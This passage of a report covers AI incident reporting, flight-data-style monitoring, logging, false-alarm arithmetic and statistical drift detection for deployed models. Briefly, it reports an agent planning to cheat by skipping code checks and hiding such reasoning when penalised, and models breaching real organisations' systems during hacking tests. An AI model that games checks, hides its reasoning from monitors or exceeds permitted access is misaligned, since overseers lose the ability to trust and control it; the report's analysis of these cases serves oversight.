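Health care has a more promising route. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. Voluntary reporting of AI safety events is one of the guidance's seven elements, according to *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* in Becker's Hospital Review. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding.

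A hospital could report AI faults to a Patient Safety Organization, which is probably the best confidential channel now open to it. If the reports name the model, an organization that works with many hospitals could also notice that the same model is failing to flag patients at several of them. Someone would still need to tell the model's provider about the fault.

The table compares the aviation system with three of the AI channels on each of the seven choices.

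| Choice | ASRS | SAFE (draft) | FLARE-AI | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning | Getting flaws to those who can fix them | Learning and public awareness |
| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation staff, to NASA | Members, to the exchange | Anyone, to recipients they choose | Anyone, to a public archive |
| Type of incident | Safety | Mainly security | Any | Any |
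| Stage of risk | Hazards and near misses | Harm and some near misses | Any | Harm and near harm |
| Compulsion | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, then expected of members | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Identity | Confidential, later anonymous | Confidential | Anonymous if the reporter wishes | Anonymous if the reporter wishes |
| What follows | Alerts and a public database | Recommended controls and some publication | Each recipient decides | Publication |

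### What would persuade each reporter

The aviation analogy is weakest on incentives. A pilot who reports to ASRS describes her own conduct and may avoid a penalty. AI faults are more often reported by a company about its own product, or by an employee or user about someone else's.

A waiver of official penalties would not protect a company from lawsuits or lost customers, and it may be worth little even as protection from regulators, who might never learn of a fault the company kept to itself. In a comment on Gabriel Accascina's CircleID essay *Safe for Whom?*, a reader named Justin Flores argues that pilots have reason to report a wrong turn because a controller may have seen it. An AI oversight body that relies on volunteered evidence, Flores says, has no such leverage. If a hospital model fails without obvious signs, the provider may reasonably expect that nobody will find out, and immunity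 then gives it little reason to come forward. Companies are more likely to report if silence also carries a risk, for example because hospitals report the same events independently or because the law requires reports of serious harm.

An engineer who reports a fault in her employer's model may lose her job even if she has done nothing wrong. She needs a recipient outside the company that will keep her name secret, and a legal ban on retaliation. Confidentiality alone may not protect her in a small team, just as it can fail to protect workers in a small rail depot. In aviation, unions help run some reporting programmes, but Wei and Heim note that AI companies have almost no unions.

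The nurse has less to fear from reporting, although she might hesitate if she had trusted a wrong score before she noticed the patient's condition. Her hospital can reassure her with a just-culture rule that protects staff who reasonably relied on the model. She mainly needs a short form and a reply to her report, since the South Australian nurses in the earlier survey named lack of feedback as their biggest barrier to reporting.

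Outside researchers who deliberately look for flaws need protection from the developer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends that developers offer these researchers safe harbours, which are promises of legal protection for people who follow agreed rules. Protecting researchers does not weaken the legal claims of people injured by the product, though a safe harbour for the developer might.

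### Should companies have a safe harbour?

SAFE's draft would have members keep detailed records of their failures but offers them no formal legal protection. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand those records and that companies will act accordingly. There is some support for this from outside AI. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately document less. If so, an unprotected reporting scheme could leave investigators with less evidence than before. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. SAFE hopes that the habit of sharing information in cybersecurity will be enough. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been very little pushback, but the companies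 with the most to disclose had not joined.

The objection to a safe harbour is that it would protect companies at the expense of the people they harm. Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI providers immunity after the containment failures of summer 2026. Companies in other industries have exploited legal cover. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach-notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Accountability may also prevent harm directly. Requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly by deterring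 careless practices.

Aviation's safe harbour excludes accidents. An AI version limited to near misses would deprive no victim of compensation for the reported event, because a near miss injures nobody, but it could still harm victims of later accidents. If a provider reports a near miss in January and the same fault kills a patient in March, a law that kept the January report out of court could deprive the family of their best evidence, because the report proves that the provider knew about the fault.

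US patient-safety law suggests a way around this, since it protects a hospital's safety analysis but leaves the medical record open to the courts. An AI law could likewise protect the analysis a company writes for the reporting channel, and leave the logs, the version history and the date the company learned of the fault available as evidence. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but would also require the lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. He would not let the company involved be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

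A narrow protection of this kind seems worth trying, but the evidence does not justify general immunity. Few railways joined C3RS, so even narrow protection may not persuade companies to take part.

### Who could play NASA's part

An AI counterpart to NASA would need to be expert and independent of both regulators and companies. SAFE would have a neutral non-profit host, but companies drafted its rules, and governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations to help define the categories and spread the lessons, without access to confidential reports.

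The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is another candidate, because it sets standards but does not regulate AI companies. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans a community for exchanging lessons about AI incidents and will examine what information organisations need to share. These plans do not include receiving confidential reports. NIST would also need people who can read a patient's chart or reconstruct a train driver's decision.

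Organisations within each industry already have people suited to handling confidential reports, and often have the trust of its staff. But a body that serves hospitals will not receive reports of the same general-purpose model failing on a railway. Pesticide reporting deals with a similar problem through local, state and national systems that pass information upwards. In a similar system for AI, a Patient Safety Organization could take a nurse's report, protect her identity, and send the model's details and a description of the fault to a central body such as NIST. That body could then compare reports across industries without learning her name.

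### What a useful report contains

A fault report can be useless if its recipients cannot tell which system failed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and the location, which can determine the applicable law. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Standards may eventually specify these fields. According to *When it comes to AI incidents*, the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering basing standards on the OECD's common reporting framework, although it lacks information that security teams need.

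For the nurse's near miss, a good report might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Event and outcome | Near miss; doctor called at 03:10, no lasting harm | Separates near misses from incidents |
| Model and version | Deterioration score 4.2.1, installed 3 March | An update may have introduced or removed the fault |
| Access route | Built into the hospital's patient-record system | The fault may lie in the connection between the two |
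| Settings | Alarm at 0.70; provider's default is 0.60 | The hospital may have changed how the model behaves |
| Inputs received | Blood result late; model assumed a normal value | Lets the provider run the case again |
| Output | Score of 0.64, no alarm | Shows how near the model came to an alarm |
| How someone noticed | Nurse thought the patient looked ill | Suggests which patients others would miss |
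| Staff response | Repeated the blood pressure, called a doctor | Shows what prevented harm |
| Who else knows | Provider told on 9 March; not public | Prevents duplicate work and affects urgency |

The late blood result and the hospital's decision to raise the alarm limit both contributed to the missed alarm. A score of 0.64 would have set off the alarm at the provider's default limit, but an analyst who saw only the inputs, and not the settings, would have blamed the late result. The provider needs to correct how the model handles missing results, and the hospital needs to reconsider its limit. A report that named only the model would probably have led to neither change.

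A nurse who reports a fault knows what she saw and did, but the version, settings and inputs are in the hospital's computers. The best arrangement is a form that takes her two minutes and software that attaches the technical record. That record could compromise confidentiality, because the time of the event and an unusual alarm limit could identify her or her hospital. Unlike NASA, which destroys its original reports, an AI channel may need to keep the inputs so that the provider can test a correction on the same case. It should store them apart from anything it publishes.

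A report on a driving model needs most of the same fields, with different technical details. Suppose a car brakes hard on a motorway because its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the driver presses the accelerator in time to avoid being hit from behind. Useful details include the software and map versions, the driving mode, the speed, the light and weather, the condition of the sensors, and the time between the braking and the driver's response. The driver could describe the shadow but might not know that an update had changed the software overnight, so an investigator also needs the car's records.

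## Monitoring data recorded during operation

Airlines routinely collect the data that aircraft record on ordinary flights, search it for signs of trouble, and try to correct the cause before anyone has an accident. This is usually called flight data monitoring in Europe and flight operational quality assurance in the United States.

### From the recorder to the crew

An unstable approach to landing is a typical target for monitoring. The aircraft is still too fast, too high, descending too steeply or not yet set up for landing at a height by which these should all have been corrected. *CAP 739* (2013), a guide from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, lists unstable approaches among the precursors of accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground or runs off the runway. Because an unstable approach can still end in a normal landing, the crew may see nothing worth reporting.

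Sensors throughout the aircraft send data to the crash-protected flight recorder and, on many aircraft, to a second device with a memory card that ground staff can easily remove. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), some of these devices store more than 2,000 measurements, most once a second. The useful measurements for an approach include airspeed, height, descent rate, engine power and the positions of the flaps and landing gear. Airlines collect the cards every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits the data after landing.

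Software on the ground then looks for *exceedances*, recorded values that cross a limit set in advance. The limits come from the aircraft's flight manual and the airline's own procedures. If an airline requires crews to set the flaps and landing gear by 1,000 feet above the airport, the UK CAA suggests three trigger levels, at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet. A crew that finishes at 700 feet triggers the first two. Another limit might flag any descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach.

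An exceedance may be false, so a team that includes experienced pilots checks it. The sensor may be faulty. Accelerometers, for example, sometimes stick and read 1.3 g in a parked aircraft, where the correct value is 1.0 g. The flight may also have been normal in a way the software didn't allow for. For instance, an aircraft that switches to a parallel runway late in its approach seems to stray from the radio beam it was following, even though the crew left it on purpose. The UK CAA advises airlines to mark false events as invalid but keep them, because they help programmers improve the software.

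If the exceedance is real and the team wants to know more, someone has to talk to the crew, but the software hides the pilots' identities from the analysts. In the American system, only a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' association, can link a flight to its crew, and only for a limited time. Nobody may follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees.

The conversation matters because the data show what the aircraft did but not why. A controller may have kept the crew high to clear other traffic, which would point to a problem with the airport's procedures rather than the pilots. If the crew haven't reported the event, under the British guidance their representative encourages them to file a report, so that the reporting system's protections apply to them. The airline may also give a pilot extra training, discreetly and not as a punishment. The airline can override the crew's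 anonymity if there is a continuing and unacceptable risk, but the UK CAA describes this as very rare.

### Trends across many flights

The FAA found combined data from many flights more useful than the detailed record of any single flight for tracing the causes of systemic problems. Analysts therefore divide the number of exceedances by a measure of exposure, such as the number of landings. If one airport has 12 late configurations in 3,000 landings and another has five in 500, their rates are 4 and 10 per 1,000 landings. The second airport deserves attention first, although it has fewer events. If the problem affects every type of aircraft that lands there, the approach procedure is more likely to be the cause than the aircraft or their crews.

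Most programmes now also keep a few measurements from every flight, including those that crossed no limit. These can show a change before any exceedance occurs. In one British example, a new procedure has raised descent rates towards the level that triggers the ground-proximity warning. In another, analysts found during a routine review of abandoned landings that one crew had waited more than 30 seconds between setting the flaps and raising the landing gear. The airline added abandoned landings to its next simulator sessions, where crews learned how easily they could forget the gear if one pilot missed a standard callout.

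Analysts can also use the same measurements to forecast unstable approaches. They can label past approaches as stable or unstable at 1,000 feet, then train a model to predict the label from the speed, height and wind a few minutes earlier. The forecast may show which conditions tend to come before an unstable approach, but not whether changing those conditions would prevent one. For example, a tailwind and a late clearance from a controller may both be more common at the same busy airport, so the tailwind could predict unstable approaches even if the late clearance causes them.

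Participation in the United States is voluntary but extensive. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, prepared for a 2026 review of the programme's paperwork, counts 57 operators with an approved programme and 4 awaiting approval. They review their trends with the FAA at least quarterly. Many also contribute to a national pool of safety data, whose members account for 99% of operations in US airspace. In Britain, operators subject to the monitoring rule must cover every aircraft rather than a sample, according to the UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*.

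### Finding flights unlike the rest

Exceedance detection finds only the problems that someone thought to set a limit for. *Anomaly detection* compares flights with one another and picks out the unusual ones. One suitable algorithm is DBSCAN, a general-purpose method that groups similar items and leaves outliers ungrouped. It could be applied to landing approaches as follows.

1. Take the same measurements from every flight at the same points, such as five measurements at each of 60 points before touchdown. Each flight becomes a list of 300 numbers.
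2. Rescale the numbers so that feet, knots and degrees count equally. Because many of them rise and fall together, a standard statistical technique can compress the 300 into perhaps ten or twenty with little loss.
3. Calculate the distance between every two flights x and y, which is d(x, y) = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². Flights with similar numbers throughout are close together.
4. Choose a radius ε and a minimum number of flights m. A flight with at least m flights within distance ε, itself included, is a "core" flight, and core flights within ε of each other belong to the same group.
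5. Flag every flight that is not a core flight and has no core flight within ε of it.

The method can find unusual combinations of values. A crew might fly slightly fast and slightly high with the engines at idle, yet cross none of the three limits. If other crews who arrive high tend to slow down early, this flight's data will be far from all of theirs. The method also works with several kinds of normal flight, because approaches to a runway among mountains, for example, can form their own group.

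"Without limits set in advance" is a slight exaggeration, because someone still has to choose ε and m. The method flags many harmless flights if the radius ε is small and misses real problems if it is large. Flagging the most unusual 1% of 100,000 flights would give experts 1,000 to review, which is worth their time only if they judge a fair share of them relevant to safety.

The bigger weakness is that the algorithm finds unusual flights, which aren't always the dangerous ones. A flight whose crew handles an engine failure perfectly will be an outlier. If nearly every crew approaches a certain airport too fast, those flights form a dense group, and the algorithm may flag the one crew that flew at the right speed. A fixed speed limit would catch the fast approaches. Airlines therefore need both fixed limits and outlier detection, along with the pilots' own reports.

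This weakness is serious for the hospital's deterioration model, because its false low scores look like the correct scores of healthy patients, who make up the largest and densest group in the data. An anomaly detector would be more likely to flag a very sick patient whom the model scored correctly than one with a false low score.

### What an AI system needs to record

A flight recorder measures an aircraft's speed whether or not the pilots have noticed it. An AI system's log has no equivalent measurement of whether an answer was right. It can record that the model gave a patient a low score, but the hospital learns that the score was wrong only from the nurse, or from a transfer to intensive care the next day. The log therefore has to hold enough detail for someone to connect the score with what happened later. It needs at least five kinds of entry:

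- Inputs, with a note of any that were missing. If the log stores only the normal value that the model substituted for the late blood result, the fault leaves no trace.
- Outputs, including the scores that set off no alarm, because a false low score sets off none.
- Versions of the model, its settings and any standing instructions.
- Overrides, meaning the occasions when staff rejected or corrected the model's output.
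- Tool use, meaning each request that an AI agent makes to other software, and the reply.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate why the replies matter with a customer-service agent that usually looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent can't reach the records and gives generic advice instead. In the conversation log alone, this would look like bad reasoning by the agent, but the tool-use log would show that the order system had rejected the request.

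Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But the same research found that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the behaviour. Investigators should therefore treat the reasoning as a clue and rely on the record of what the agent did.

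Overrides provide a check on accuracy with little extra work, because each one records an expert's disagreement with the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) describes how a hospital might use overrides with a tool for detecting bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's error for one patient. Software stores the diagnoses for audit, a senior radiologist reviews them, and a safety officer watches for drift across many patients. However, overrides include only the errors that somebody noticed, so a fall in their number could mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking it.

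Providers of AI systems usually screen this material automatically in stages, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Fast filters check inputs and outputs while the system is in use, and slower, more thorough programs then examine whatever the filters flagged. Other programs periodically review the stored logs in bulk, which can reveal failures that are invisible in any single use. The filters they describe mainly detect harmful content or breaches of the provider's policies, so they may miss other errors, such as a wrong risk score for a patient.

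Logs can contain sensitive information about patients, so the hospital and the provider should agree before any incident on what to keep and who may see it.

### Who noticed the failures in Microsoft's AI services

Sidhu and colleagues took their figure for incidents reported by people, 38.3%, from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The study used Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers counted an incident as AI-related if it belonged to a service such as Azure OpenAI, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, or if its title contained a word such as "GPT". They found hundreds of thousands of these incidents and compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. They also read the records of a smaller set of severe incidents to classify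 the symptoms and causes.

| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to contain an incident (arbitrary units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

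The AI services' monitors thus missed more incidents and raised more false alarms than those of other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to how new the AI services were, with 45.9% still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of cloud service. One monitor raised an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls failed within an hour. Such a monitor will detect an outage but not a fluent wrong answer, because the call that produced the answer succeeded. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the main symptom was output of this kind or a faulty content filter, and users often reported these incidents.

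The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because any new service might have few monitors at first. The data also come from one company and end in February 2024, and monitoring may have improved since. Above all, the study includes only incidents that someone or something detected, so the 61.7% that monitors caught is a share of detected incidents, not of all faults. If fluent wrong answers are the hardest faults to notice, monitors probably miss more than 38.3% of all faults.

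When staff report a fault that the monitors missed, analysts can use the report to test the monitors. For aircraft, the UK CAA recommends that if a pilot clearly describes an event but the software recorded no exceedance, analysts should check the data and the software's rules. A hospital can do the same with the nurse's report by asking why nothing flagged the low score and whether a new check would have.

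### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector could examine every use of the model, but serious faults are so rare that even an accurate detector is hard to use. For example, a model might have 1,000,000 uses a day, of which 10 are faulty. A detector that catches 90% of the faulty uses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the sound ones would correctly flag about 9 uses a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

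It catches 9 of the 10 faults. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 uses, which is about 1,000 false alerts. Of the 1,009 alerts in total, fewer than 1% are real. In general, if a share p of uses is faulty, and the detector catches a share s of the faulty uses and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, then the share of alerts that are real is

sp ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)].

When p is very small, the result depends mostly on how f compares with p. Here the detector wrongly flags 1 sound use in 1,000, but only 1 use in 100,000 is faulty, so false alerts far outnumber true ones. Raising s from 90% to 100% would add only one true alert a day.

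At five minutes per alert, staff would need 84 hours a day to review them all. A single hospital has fewer alerts but the same ratio of false to true ones. With 500 patients scored hourly, the deterioration model produces 12,000 scores a day. The detector would raise about 12 false alerts a day and one true alert roughly every nine days. Staff who have dismissed more than a hundred alerts in a row are unlikely to examine the next one carefully. The UK CAA likewise treats large numbers of false cockpit warnings as a risk in their own right, because pilots who are used to them may respond poorly to a real one.

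Three changes would make the alerts more useful.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Second check keeps 90% of true alerts and 1% of false ones | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Detector runs only on 10,000 uses with a late blood result | 9 | 10 | 47% |

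Providers screen in stages because the second check can filter out false alerts from the first, but the benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless inputs, far more than 1% of the false alerts will get through.

The last row assumes that all 10 faults occur among the 1% of uses with a late result. In that case the same detector becomes about fifty times better at directing attention, because someone has found a precursor and can apply the detector only where it occurs. A single good report from a nurse could identify that precursor. But a detector confined to late results will miss every fault with a different cause, so the hospital should still check a random sample of the other scores.

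Only 11.0% of the alarms from Microsoft's monitors were false, which is compatible with these figures because a monitor like the one with the 4% limit measures the failure rate over many calls, so a single odd result doesn't trigger it. Such a monitor would also never raise an alarm over 10 faults in a million uses. That may be tolerable for an online service, but in a hospital each of those faults could harm a patient.

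### Records that nobody read

A complete log is no use as a warning until someone examines it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking abilities. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets, but a mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. These tests were not deployments, and they ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally applies to its public products.

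Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. The company began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach by its own models. It found suspicious records that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Evidence of the earliest incidents had therefore been in storage for at least twelve weeks, and the company found it in about two days once it had a reason to search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the breaches either.

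The search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. The reviewers found these quickly because they knew to look for signs of internet access in tests that should have had none. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and the outside firm that ran the tests could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. This is the company's own account. When it disclosed the incidents, it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

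Flight data programmes guard against this kind of delay by making the review routine. The UK CAA advises airlines to process recordings on a regular schedule and, ideally, to do an initial check before the aircraft's next flight, so that engineers learn of any unreported hard landing that may have damaged the structure. For an AI system, the equivalent is a named person who checks the logs at fixed times against a list of questions, such as how many scores the model computed with results missing.

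The list will always be incomplete, which is a reason to keep old logs. Airlines used to destroy most flight data after a set period, but the UK CAA now considers long-term records essential. Anthropic could search for breaches dating back to April only because it still had the transcripts. If the hospital discovers in June that its model mishandles late blood results, stored logs would let it find every patient since installation who received a low score while a result was missing.

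## Detecting a decline in a deployed model's performance

The deterioration model had mishandled late blood results ever since the hospital installed it, but other faults develop later. A model can lose accuracy even when its code stays the same and every component works, because patients, equipment and medical practice change after its training data is collected.

### How a model gets worse

*Data drift* is a change in a model's inputs. When a hospital opens a cancer ward, its deterioration model will receive data from patients unlike those in the training data. A driving model trained on city streets may encounter snow or a new style of lane marking. Changed equipment can also cause drift even if the patients stay the same, for example when a new laboratory analyser gives slightly higher readings for the same blood. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*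 (2025) reports that researchers most often attribute drift in clinical AI to subtle changes in the input data, such as those caused by a new scanning protocol or a replaced device.

In *concept drift*, the inputs look familiar but their relation to the outcome has changed. Suppose the hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier. A fever and a fast pulse then lead to collapse less often, so the model overestimates the risk.

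Software updates can also change a model's results, including updates to other products that feed data into it. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, describes a breast-screening site that used a commercial AI tool to read mammograms. After a routine software upgrade to the mammography system, the tool's recall rate tripled to nearly half of all studies. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, and the unchanged tool was highly sensitive to both. The site calibrated a new threshold for the upgraded software, which brought the recall rate back to what clinicians expected while the tool still detected most cancers.

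The College's other example is an update to an AI tool that measures nodules in the lungs. Auditors ran the old and new versions on the same scans and got different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison can't show which version was right, but if a patient has one scan before the update and one after it, a nodule may seem to have grown when only the software has changed.

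The mammography fault was easy to notice because it could have overwhelmed the staff with work. If the upgrade had instead cut the recall rate to a third, the staff would have had less to do, and the missed cancers might not have been discovered for months or years.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A hospital can watch what goes into a model, what comes out, or how often the output turns out to be right.

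| What to watch | When it is available | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | New equipment, missing results, unfamiliar patients | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes |
| Outputs | At once | A sudden rise or fall in alerts | Errors that leave the number of alerts unchanged |
| Accuracy against outcomes | After seconds, days or years | A decline from any cause, if it is large enough | Errors in cases whose outcome nobody learns |

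Input monitoring is fast but can raise an alarm over a harmless change. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organisation, uses a model to predict which chronic patients are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in one of the model's inputs, the latest blood level of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Clalit then reran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) presents this as a success for monitoring, but concedes that the drift could have affected the final score if the model had relied more on that input. The alarm detected a real change in the input but gave Clalit little information about the accuracy of the predictions.

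Missing a real decline is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors that worked without outcome data gave a reliable signal. One compared 22 inputs at every step and raised occasional alerts even before the drift began, because with so many comparisons some will cross the alert limit by chance.

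Output monitoring would have caught the mammography fault on the first busy day. But a model that misses ten more sick patients and flags ten more healthy ones produces the same number of alerts as before. The number can also rise without any decline in performance, such as during an influenza outbreak.

Only outcomes show directly whether the model is making more errors. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore looks only for changes that substantially increase a model's expected loss, a numerical measure of its errors. A hospital still has reason to monitor inputs and outputs, because changes in them can prompt an early check of the model's accuracy.

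### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose the hospital learns the true outcome of some cases, and the model has so far been wrong in 5% of them. The hospital wants to know quickly if the error rate rises to 10%. It can use the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The test adds up evidence from case to case, whereas comparing one month's error rate with the next discards the evidence from earlier months. A single month may also contain too few cases to distinguish a real increase in errors from chance.

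Each case receives a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely its result would be at a 10% error rate than at 5%:

- For an error, the score is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = +0.693.
- For a correct case, it is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = −0.054.

The running total S starts at zero. After case t, with score w, it becomes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ),

and the test raises an alarm when S reaches 4. The total can never fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't build up a credit that would delay the detection of a later decline. A short sequence might go as follows.

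| Cases | Change in the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 correct | None, because it is already at zero | 0 |
| 1 error | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 8 correct | −0.432 | 0.261 |
| 1 error | +0.693 | 0.954 |
| 4 correct | −0.216 | 0.738 |
| 1 error | +0.693 | 1.431 |

It takes about 13 correct cases to cancel one error. Six errors in a row would lift the total from zero to 4.16 and set off the alarm at once, but a decline usually appears as a slow climb. At an error rate of 5%, the average score per case is

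0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054 = −0.017,

so the total keeps sinking back towards zero. At 10%, it is

0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = +0.021,

and the total climbs. Dividing 4 by the unrounded gain of 0.0207 gives roughly 190 cases. As a check, 190 cases with 19 errors add 13.17 and subtract 9.23, which leaves the total at 3.94, just short of the alarm. The division ignores the resets at zero, which shorten the average to about 160 cases, but it is close enough for planning.

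A labelled case is one whose outcome is known. If a hospital learns the outcome of one randomly chosen case in ten, it must use the model about 1,900 times to collect 190 labelled cases. By then the model has made about 190 errors, 95 more than it would have made at the old rate. A hospital that labels ten cases a week would need 19 weeks to label 190.

Larger declines are easier to detect. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the same test would take about 42 labelled cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) derives a similar relationship for its own method, in which the expected delay depends inversely on the increase in the model's loss. If the error rate rose only to about 7.2%, increases and decreases in the CUSUM would balance on average, and the total would reach 4 only through a chance run of errors.

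A severe decline for a small group can look like a small decline overall. If children make up 5% of patients and the model's error rate for them rises from 5% to 25%, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%. Interviewees in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly described drift, and one reported a model that worked very well for one group and failed for others. Testing each group separately would help, but each group has fewer cases, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

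### False alarms and continuous checking

A sound model will also set off the CUSUM eventually, because errors can cluster by chance. The alarm level determines how often these false alarms occur. The last column below comes from a standard approximation.

| Alarm level | Labelled cases to detect a rise to 10% | Labelled cases between false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 145 | About 1,300 |
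| 4 | About 190 | About 3,800 |
| 5 | About 240 | About 11,000 |

Raising the alarm level by one point adds about 50 cases to the delay in detecting a decline and roughly triples the time between false alarms. At ten labelled cases a week, a level of 4 would produce a false alarm about once every seven years. If 300 hospitals each ran such a test separately, there would be a false alarm at one of them about every nine days. If they pooled their cases in one test, it would take less than half a day to collect the 190 cases needed to detect a decline that affected all of them.

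Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for repeated checking because the risk of a false alarm accumulates. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, someone who runs it every week on fresh data has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A hospital that looks at a chart every day and acts when the line seems bad has the same problem, because it is informally running a repeated test.

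Some tests stay valid however often anyone looks. One version uses the same scores as the CUSUM but leaves out the reset at zero. It is easiest to understand as a bet against the model. The gambler starts with £1, which doubles with every error and shrinks by about 5% with every correct case. At an error rate of 5% the bet is fair, since the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95) = 1.

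In a fair bet of this kind, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, so a hospital that raises an alarm at £20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the model. However, the method is slow to detect a decline after the model has performed well for a long time. A thousand cases of good performance reduce the stake to almost nothing, and the error rate would then have to stay at 10% for about 950 labelled cases before the hospital raised an alarm.

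*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a form of CUSUM that runs for a fixed period and adjusts its alarm level along the way, so that the total chance of a false alarm in that period stays near a chosen figure such as 10%. The method also allows for uncertainty about the model's initial accuracy. In the paper's simulations, the false-alarm rate was too high when the initial sample was small and close to the target when the sample was larger.

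Sample size matters just as much for simpler audits. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the illustrative example of an AI tool whose rate of disagreement with radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, and suggests a targeted review. If each audit covered 100 cases, disagreements would rise from three to eight, which could easily be chance. With 500 cases in each, they would rise from 15 to 40, which would be hard to explain by chance. A model's performance also fluctuates during use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model assessed by AUC, a standard measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. A hospital that looked only at the worst weeks might have concluded that the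 model was failing.

### When outcomes come late or never

The delay in detecting a decline is the time needed to collect enough cases plus the time each outcome takes to arrive. For the deterioration model, most patients' outcomes are known within a day or so. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, they take a month. In the simulation described above, which assumed 300 cases a day, a test with immediate outcomes detected the decline shortly after it began, and a one-week wait for outcomes delayed the alarm accordingly. With waits of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the test raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

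Some of a driving model's predictions can be checked within seconds. For example, its prediction of where a cyclist will be in two seconds can be compared with the cyclist's actual position two seconds later. But it may never be possible to tell whether a sudden stop was necessary, because stopping prevents the collision that would have proved it.

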